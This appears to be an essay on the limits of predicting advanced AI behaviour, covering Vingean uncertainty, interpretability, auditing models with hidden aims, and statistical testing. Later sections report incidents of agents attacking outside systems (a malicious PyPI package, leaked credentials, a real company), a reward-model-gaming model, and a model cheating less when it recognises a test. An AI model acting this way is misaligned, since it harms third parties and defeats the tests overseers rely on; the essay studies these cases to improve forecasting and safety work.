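1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can predict its decisions.

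In 1993, the science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology seriously felt "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not work out what minds greater than their own would do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more limited version in 2008, describing a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". As a system becomes more capable, we grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident that it will achieve its goals. Later writers named this idea Vingean uncertainty.

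The standard illustration is a chess game between a strong club player rated 1,800 and a program rated 3,400. The Elo formula, which chess organisations use for ratings, gives the program an expected score of 99.99%, so almost anyone can predict the winner. But the club player can't predict the program's moves. If he could do so at the board throughout the game, he could play those moves himself and would be as strong as the program.

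#### Must a predictor equal the mind it predicts?

That reasoning holds for a player with no help and limited time, but it fails when the predictor has more time or better tools. A calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, but anyone with a pencil and enough time can predict its answers. A club player who runs a copy of the opposing chess program on a laptop can predict every move it makes without getting any better at chess.

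A defender of the proof could correctly answer that the player and the laptop together are as strong as the program. But then the proof doesn't limit what people can predict with computers, which forecasters of AI can use.

The proof also concerns predicting every decision, and some decisions are easy to predict. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. Noughts and crosses is so small a game that anyone who has thought about it for an hour will find few surprises in perfect play. Superior ability makes exact moves hard to predict only where there are many good options and the forecaster doesn't know them all.

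A system also doesn't have to be more capable than people to surprise them. Yampolskiy quotes a discussion of "cognitive uncontainability", the idea that people can't conceive of all the strategies open to an AI. According to that discussion, even a less capable AI might surprise us by searching among options that humans handle badly. Yampolskiy's own rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, doesn't fit this case well.

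#### When the outcome is predictable

Yampolskiy cites several people who thought that much about superintelligence would be predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected it to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and suggested that we might be able to predict what it would do there from its creators' values. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that we can at least rule out anything the laws of physics forbid.

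To predict an outcome in this way, a forecaster has to know the system's goal and what is achievable. Both are easy to know in chess, because the programmers wrote down what counts as winning and nobody doubts that a stronger player can beat a weaker one. In mathematics, a forecaster can be wrong about what is achievable. Someone who believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in September 2026 would have forecast that no AI, however capable, would find a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. That forecast would have been wrong even though they knew the goal.

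### Running an exact copy

The example of the laptop at the chessboard suggests a general reply to Wolfram and Yampolskiy. Anyone with an exact copy of a frozen model can predict its reply to a prompt by running the copy first on the same prompt, with the same seed, software and arithmetic. They don't have to match the model in ability or understand any of its weights. Wolfram concedes this for rule 30, whose middle column he calls completely "predictable" at some level, since anyone can run the rule.

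If the seed is unknown, the copy still gives the exact probabilities for the next token. Running it a thousand times on a given complaint would give a good estimate of how often the shop's model sends that complaint to the wrong desk.

The formula from Zhou and colleagues does not distinguish between running a copy of the model and predicting it. A copy is one more predictor, available to any forecaster with enough computation to run the model. Irreducibility then means only that predictors that use less computation do worse. This hardly matters for a single reply, since an operator that can run the model once can usually run it twice. If the model only writes text, the operator doesn't need the second run either, because it can hold the reply back until someone has read it.

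The method is much less help in four situations.

**The input is unknown.** To predict how the model will behave next month, even with a copy of it, the shop's owner would have to predict what customers will write. That may be no easier than predicting the model's behavior without a copy.

**The system interacts with the world.** An agent's later prompts contain the results of its earlier commands. Predicting what Jer Crane's tool would do by running a copy of it would also have required copies of the website, the database and the access rights. Engineers can often copy software environments, but they can't copy the people who will answer an agent's emails.

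Even a perfect copy of the model can fail to predict its choice if the forecast can affect that choice. Suppose the shop adds its forecast, either billing or delivery, to the prompt and tells the model to choose the other desk. If the model follows the instruction, the forecast will be wrong. This is how *D* makes *H* fail in the halting problem, and it works against any forecaster. The shop can avoid the problem by not showing the model the forecast.

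**Running a copy can be too slow or too expensive.** Running a copy of a system to predict what it will do gives a warning only if the original waits for the result, and a self-driving car about to hit something can't wait. A company that wants to know the result of a training run before paying for it gains nothing by paying for an identical run first.

**A claim may cover every input, but each run tests only one prompt.** Suppose the shop's software pays out a million pounds whenever the SHA-256 hash of a complaint begins with eight zeros in hexadecimal. Anyone can read this rule and run a copy of the software to see immediately whether a given complaint triggers the payout. The chance for each complaint is about one in 4.3 billion. But a fraudster trying to write a complaint that triggers it, or an auditor looking for an example, knows no better method than trying billions of them.

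### Is prediction a deeper problem than alignment?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that prediction is more fundamental than alignment, the problem of building AI whose values match our own. They argue that we can't know a system is aligned without predicting what it will tend to bring about.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the reply that knowing a system's goal is enough for prediction. We can be sure that the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, will help it win, even if we can't foresee the move. But developers of today's models don't specify the goal directly, so they have to find out what the model has learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes or to like red floors, and the difference might not show until it has red paint and can paint the floor itself.

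They also suspect that the prediction problem has no solution. On their account, deliberation is weighing reasons for and against an action, and nobody can be certain of the result before weighing them. If a fairly simple algorithm could predict with certainty whether an AI's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance. Since that is impossible, they conclude that no such algorithm exists.

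Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument does not rule out probabilistic forecasts. For example, a person can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. The two argue, however, that a probabilistic method would need proven margins of error. They appeal to the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which they read as saying that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A thermostat casts doubt on that reading, because it controls a room's temperature with a single switch and its structure is nothing like that of the air in the room.

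The argument also assumes that the predictor is simpler than the AI, which an exact copy isn't. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a predictor as capable as the AI would be just as dangerous and would need a predictor of its own. But a copy whose commands go only to a log file can't delete anything, so nobody has to predict its behavior before running it. This depends on keeping the copy isolated from real systems, which can't be taken for granted because models entered real computer systems during tests in 2026.

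The claim that prediction must be solved before alignment is right for anyone who wants assurance before releasing a system. A model could be aligned without anyone being able to show it, but its developer would then be relying on luck. Solving prediction would not solve alignment, though, because a system can be predictably harmful.

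## What interpretability could remove

Running an exact copy of a frozen model predicts its reply to only one prompt at a time. Interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, might support predictions about many prompts at once. It can produce three different things, and the shop's two-weight sorter gives an example of each:

- An explanation after the event: the late-fee complaint went to the delivery desk because −3 for "late" outweighed +2 for "charged".
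- A forecast for a new input: if a customer writes "You charged me and the parcel was late", that complaint will go to delivery too.
- A general claim: every complaint that contains both words will go to delivery, whatever else is in it.

Only forecasts and general claims reduce unpredictability, because an explanation of an event comes after it has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, which investigators read afterwards. The agent described the attack as "outside intended scope", but added that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same. This explains a good deal, but it came too late to prevent the attack. It could still improve later forecasts, for instance by giving developers a reason to watch agents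 given impossible tasks.

### Tracing one answer

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on how to follow a language model's steps towards an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorised a similar sentence.

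A model's layers contain units called neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons, using a much larger number of units called features. If *y* is the output of the real neurons in a layer and *ŷ* is the imitation, training makes this total as small as possible:

(sum over layers of ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖²) + *λ* × (a penalty for active features)

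The squared term keeps the imitation accurate, and the penalty, weighted by *λ*, keeps most features switched off at any moment. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them. Some features responded to Texas, for example, and others made the model more likely to name a capital.

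For a particular prompt, the method holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and adds a correction for the imitation's errors. One feature's direct influence on another is then its activity times the strength of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", while "say a capital" has an activity of 3 and a connection of 1. Together they contribute 2 + 3 = 5. If "say Austin" switches on only above 4, suppressing "Texas" should switch it off, because only 3 remains.

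An attribution graph maps all these influences, and a circuit is a group of connected features that does a particular job. After the researchers removed weak influences and grouped similar features, the graph for the Dallas prompt had a route from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also had a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

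The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not be expected to give that answer.

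The forecast of the swap's result was correct, but it concerned a laboratory experiment. Anyone who had seen the model answer a few such questions could have guessed, without looking inside it, that it would answer "Sacramento" to the Oakland prompt. Knowing a model's internals is more valuable when its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next.

### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is for explaining answers the model had already given, which is easier than forecasting an answer. The published cases come from the successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

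Ameisen and colleagues measured the imitation more directly on a smaller model with 18 layers. Run on its own, the largest imitation chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or gave a probability above 80%. When the researchers intervened in both networks, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over the following layers.

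The method can fail completely on strange prompts. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in jumbled capital and small letters, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph for the jumbled words was error correction, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They weren't surprised, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a serious weakness for forecasters, because past tests are also least helpful on strange prompts. Ratti counts adversarial attacks, in which changing a few pixels can make an image network fail, among the errors that scientists struggle to anticipate.

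General claims are even harder to establish. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A researcher who had labelled a feature "say 'during'" after seeing a few examples would have been wrong about some of the other prompts. Researchers overgeneralized even with addition, which should be the best case because they can check a feature against every pair of small numbers. They at first thought a feature for sums like 6 + 9 covered every sum ending in 5, including 7 + 8.

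### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Researchers can test whether looking inside a model helps by training one with a hidden aim and asking investigators to identify that aim. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models, which score answers during post-training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the aim, and the team that could only talk to it did not. That is encouraging, but only four teams took part, and the successful ones could search the training data as well as the weights.

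Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a model of this kind, whose aim they already knew. Features for reward-model quirks were active whenever the text was formatted as a conversation with the assistant, even if the conversation was unrelated to the quirks. An auditor who noticed this would have a reason to ask about the quirks. The insecure code in Betley and colleagues' study didn't give that kind of clue.

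When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Two possible explanations lead to different forecasts. If the model had only learned to mention chocolate in recipes, the problem should be limited to recipes, but if it was trying to please reward models, it might also exploit quirks that nobody had trained it to exploit. The graph showed both mechanisms, and the recipe habit was stronger. Suppressing the features for reward-model quirks still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the aim of pleasing reward models also contributed.

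Later work suggests that auditors may not need the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. One describes a target model's internal activity in words, and the other reconstructs the activity from the description alone. AI agents with these descriptions beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to its training data. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the pair could also achieve by using false descriptions as a code, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention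 one.

Ordinary neurons may be more useful for interpretability than researchers used to think. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. It also reports that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the model's lower test scores after unlearning would forecast that it couldn't help an attacker. Examining the neurons would make the developer less confident in that forecast.

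In all these experiments, someone had deliberately changed the model or was at least looking for a particular kind of problem. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and an audit would detect such an aim 25% of the time, with no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance is still 7.7%. If the audit would detect the aim 95% of the time, the chance would fall to 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method's failure to find a problem would be only modest evidence of safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists auditing and monitoring among the field's unsolved problems. VandeHei and Allen report that Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that audits were "starting to get really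 hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

### Predicting a wrong answer before the model writes it

Researchers can sometimes forecast a model's behavior without identifying a circuit, by using a probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activity. The formula is often the same as the complaint sorter's, with a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers as the score. The probe's output could be the probability that the model's next answer will be right.

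In 2025 Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried this on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They recorded each model's activity after it read a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be correct more accurately than the models' stated confidence did. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, but much less well on mathematics. Hadas Orgad and colleagues had found in 2024 that probes for errors often fail on kinds of task they weren't trained on.

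If a model is right 70% of the time, a forecaster who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right has an average squared error of 0.21. A probe could reduce that error. Suppose it divides the questions into two equal groups, and the model is right 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. If the forecaster uses those rates instead, the average errors in the groups are 0.09 and 0.25, so the overall error falls to 0.17.

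This improvement doesn't require understanding the model. The probe learns from past successes and failures, as the thermostat's owner did, but it has better information. Like the owner's method, it may stop working when conditions change. Someone who understood why the model fails might be able to predict when the probe will stop working.

### Understanding that shortens a proof

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues found a way to test whether an explanation supports a general claim. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest number in a list. In the main version, each list had four numbers from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. Running a model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is without any knowledge of how it works, but a shorter proof has to use some of that knowledge.

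The models mostly worked by giving larger numbers more attention and copying whatever got the most. A simplified version shows why knowing this helps. Suppose each number *x* gets attention in proportion to e^(2*x*), and the answer is always right if the largest number gets at least 80% of the total. (If the largest number appears more than once, its shares are added together.) When every other number is at least 2 smaller, the largest gets at least

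1/(1 + 3e^(−4)) = 95%

This line of arithmetic covers every list in which no number is exactly 1 below the largest. There are 63⁴ + 1 of those, so the model must be right on at least 93.9% of all lists. A second line covers lists in which exactly one number is 1 below the largest:

1/(1 + e^(−2) + 2e^(−4)) = 85%

That adds 4 × 63³ lists and raises the share of lists covered by the guarantee to 99.86%. The other 24,066 lists need more lines or individual checks, although the model may well be right on all of them.

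Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies for proving such guarantees about their real models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model and usually guaranteed less. Proofs that followed the model's mechanism more faithfully gave stronger guarantees.

Real weights also have small irregularities that no simple description captures. In the simplified model, suppose the exponent rises by anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 between one number and the next, instead of always by 2. The first line still guarantees 87%, but the second now guarantees only 76%, below the 80% needed. Unless the proof lists the irregularities one by one, the guarantee drops back to 93.9%. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of errors like these as a main obstacle to the approach. Their models had only one layer, and in a large language model the errors can build up across many more.

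### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if researchers could see everything inside a network, finding the circuits behind its behavior might take too much searching. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to find circuits in simple layered networks. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on one given input is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as 3-SAT. Finding the smallest circuit that works on every input is probably harder still. For many versions of the problem, accepting an approximate answer doesn't help.

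Testing every subset of units is infeasible, since a network of only 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets. Deleting one unit at a time can also give misleading results. If one unit adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing either one changes the output, so both look essential, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

These results, like the one about checking networks, concern the worst case, and Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier goals. For example, a researcher can delete units until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one unit it needs to do so, though it may be far from the smallest such circuit. It might be enough to explain one answer, but using it to forecast is riskier because it may do something quite different on the next input.

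### The case against taking models apart

Some critics think researchers should expect little from mechanistic interpretability. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. If someone could, they suggest, the model could probably have been much smaller. A summary would also leave out the unusual cases, where dangers often arise.

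They add that the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output, barely changed in a 2020 test when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. Google DeepMind spent months studying one circuit in its 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model, and its explanation of the circuit worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which extract features similarly to Anthropic's method, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

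The warning about unusual cases applies mainly to explanations whose limits nobody knows. The two-line proof about the largest number leaves out 24,066 lists, but anyone who reads it can work out which lists those are and test them. No one can yet work out which cases an explanation of a large language model leaves out, so the warning still applies to those explanations.

The comparison with the weather is less damaging, since meteorologists do use physics, just not at the level of single molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they prefer "representation engineering", which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. The disagreement is therefore about how detailed a useful description has to be. They judged interpretability's record in May 2025, and auditing results have improved since then. But Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually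 detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the old complaint about baselines still applies.

The leading teams have also moved away from trying to explain everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main goal had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of bad behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

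One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools for reading unwritten steps are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that translates activity in the middle of a model into the concepts it represents. They report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than earlier versions did, but call the work preliminary.

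The new priorities favour explanations and short-range warnings over general claims. A monitor that detects a plan to delete a database just before the agent issues the command could have saved Jer Crane three days of repairs. But it wouldn't have helped him predict, when he chose the agent, whether the agent would ever form such a plan. Lindsey's team still hopes to anticipate how training will shape future models, which would require more general knowledge.

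### What a perfect reading would leave out

If researchers could one day read a large frozen model as easily as the two-weight sorter, that would remove any surprise that comes from not knowing what the model has learned. A developer could discover a hidden aim without thinking of the right question.

A perfect reading of a model, like an exact copy of it, wouldn't reveal what customers will write next month, what notes an agent will save or how a random draw will come out. If the model learns in use, the reading would show how a given complaint would change it, but not which complaints will arrive. If the developer replaces the model, someone has to read the new one.

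Interpretability also couldn't provide a shortcut for a computation that has none. If part of a model had learned to compute something like a cryptographic hash, researchers would still have to run that part to get its result. But they could identify which of the model's actions depend on it, and the developer could block those actions until someone had checked them.

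## What testing could remove

A developer who can't read a model can still evaluate it by running it on chosen inputs and inferring how it will behave on others. The owner of the sealed thermostat did this by keeping a record, which he trusted only for conditions like those he had recorded. We can use simple statistics to work out how much such a record proves.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop tries its language model on 3,000 complaints, picked at random from those its customers send, and the model never promises a refund. It might still promise one occasionally. If it did so on a fraction *p* of complaints, the chance of getting 3,000 clean results in a row would be

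(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So either the true rate is below 0.1%, or the shop has had luck that comes up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a quick estimate of it.

A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 unwanted refunds in a million complaints. The shop would need about 3 million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

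The calculation uses no information about how the model works. The same test record gives the same bound for the two-weight sorter and a network with a trillion weights, so neither opacity nor size weakens it. Random draws don't weaken it either, because every test includes them. Irreducible computation doesn't prevent testing, since testing a model means running it. But the bound depends on assumptions about the tests, and some of the alleged sources of unpredictability can make those assumptions false.

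The bound holds only if the tests come from the same distribution as the later uses. If customers start asking about fees without using the word "charged", one of the three versions of the three-weight sorter will misroute their messages even though it made no errors in testing, while the other two will route them correctly. The bound can fail when a new kind of input depends on something that training left undetermined.

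The tests also have to be independent. If the shop made its 3,000 complaints by changing the names and dates in 30 originals, it would effectively have closer to 30 tests, and the bound would be about 10%. An agent's saved notes can also break independence, because a note from one test may change the result of the next. Copies of a frozen model share their weights, so if one mishandles a new kind of complaint, the others probably will too.

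Finally, the system has to stay the same. This assumption fails if the system learns while in use, receives new instructions or has its model replaced. A larger replacement model may also have abilities that the old tests did not cover.

### Which answers will be wrong

Even when all the assumptions hold, an average score predicts the same chance of success for every question. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but nobody can tell from that figure whether it will solve a particular problem. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue that testers should measure what each question demands.

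They wrote 18 scales for this purpose. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and the top category is 5 or more. A question about where a child will look for a marble that was moved while she was out of the room might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and checked its ratings against people's ratings.

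They then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale from how its success changed with the level of demand. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They forecast that the model will fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. To make better forecasts, they trained a separate predictor that used the demand levels and how hard the answer was to guess. It did better than predictors that used the text of the questions, especially on tasks and tests it wasn't trained on.

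A plain average is least useful on new tasks, so this is a real gain, and it requires no access to the model's weights. The shop could rate each complaint as it arrived and give the most demanding ones to a clerk. But these forecasts are about whether a model can do something. Leaving Jer Crane's database alone would have been easy for his tool, so a measure of difficulty would probably not have warned him. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for traits that affect safety, which would be harder because testers have fewer examples of serious failures to learn from.

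#### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, including how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, they passed only 86% of the families on average.

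Some drop is inevitable. If passing a family takes 16 correct answers, four on each of four variants, a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in some of the questions. A forecaster can therefore learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects.

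The failure rates are probably higher than for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. They also keep 432 of the 544 questions private. If developers could train a model on the questions, a good score would no longer be much evidence of how the model would do on other questions.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

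If a model refuses 1,000 dangerous requests, the developer still doesn't know how close it came to complying. Its chance of complying with one of them might have been one in 10,000 or one in a billion. For each test query, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the "elicitation probability", which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies or, if the behaviour is a particular wording, calculate it from the model's token probabilities.

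In a larger set of queries, the riskiest one will usually be worse, and the researchers found that it gets worse in a regular way. If *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among *n*, then approximately

log(1/*p*(*n*)) = *c*/*n*^*k*

where *c* and *k* are constants. The researchers fit a curve of this form to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extend it to larger numbers.

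Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a chance of one in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, the left-hand side falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. It should be about 2.67 for 10,000 queries, a chance of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 60. A test with one reply to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing, yet 100,000 queries are forecast to include one that works about once in 60 tries.

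Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the other forecasts must have been much less accurate. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they made up only 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

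The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that the risk increases gradually from one query to the next. In the earlier example of software that pays out a million pounds when the hash of a complaint begins with eight zeros, nearly every complaint the shop could test has an elicitation probability of exactly 0, so there would be no trend to extend. A model with a secret password that switches on bad behaviour would cause the same problem.

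### Exercises on the real internet

In 2026, differences between tests and reality led to several break-ins. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

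Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

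Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its later experiments cast doubt on this explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about the outputs of only about 1% of its actions.

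The researchers also re-ran the model from just before it committed to its plan, with extra evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of these runs, up from about 11%, it wrote that its target might be real, but it still acted outside the exercise in around 45%, as before. It gave up its original way of uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

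#### Which source explains the incidents

Learning during use is a poor explanation, since nothing in the assessment suggests that the models' weights changed during the runs. But the models' own recent actions did affect their behavior. A reminder to stay within the exercise made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

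Chance played a part. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it usually continued attacking when researchers re-ran it from that point. But chance alone doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. Greater ability doesn't explain much either, because the research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and showed more concern about harming real systems.

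Testing could have revealed the behaviour. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its limits, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These rates are hard to apply to the real world because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the exercise was simulated, but they do show that running the model in suitable conditions could have given a warning.

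The incidents are best explained by the outcome of training, combined with conditions that earlier tests had left out. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by accepting that a task was impossible. The version without those exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it more usable. It now considers this a mistake, although it hasn't found a single root cause. No one noticed the problem by reading the weights because the weights are opaque.

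A similar incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If that is close to the true rate, ten runs in the same conditions would have had about a 90% chance of showing the problem, while more tests of the earlier kind might never have shown it.

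### When a model can recognise a test

In some of these incidents, a model treated real systems as simulated. Researchers also worry that a model may correctly recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Two terms from cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, are useful here. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Tests of an aware model can still show how it normally behaves if its behaviour doesn't depend on that belief.

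Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 and found internal signs that the model's awareness of being evaluated had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, these percentages don't measure how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

One small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task.

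Suppose a model really cheated 34% of the time in use and 7% of the time when it recognised a test. If it recognised every test, 3,000 tests would give an estimate between about 6% and 8%. Running another 3,000 would narrow that range without moving it towards 34%, so the developer would become more confident in the wrong figure.

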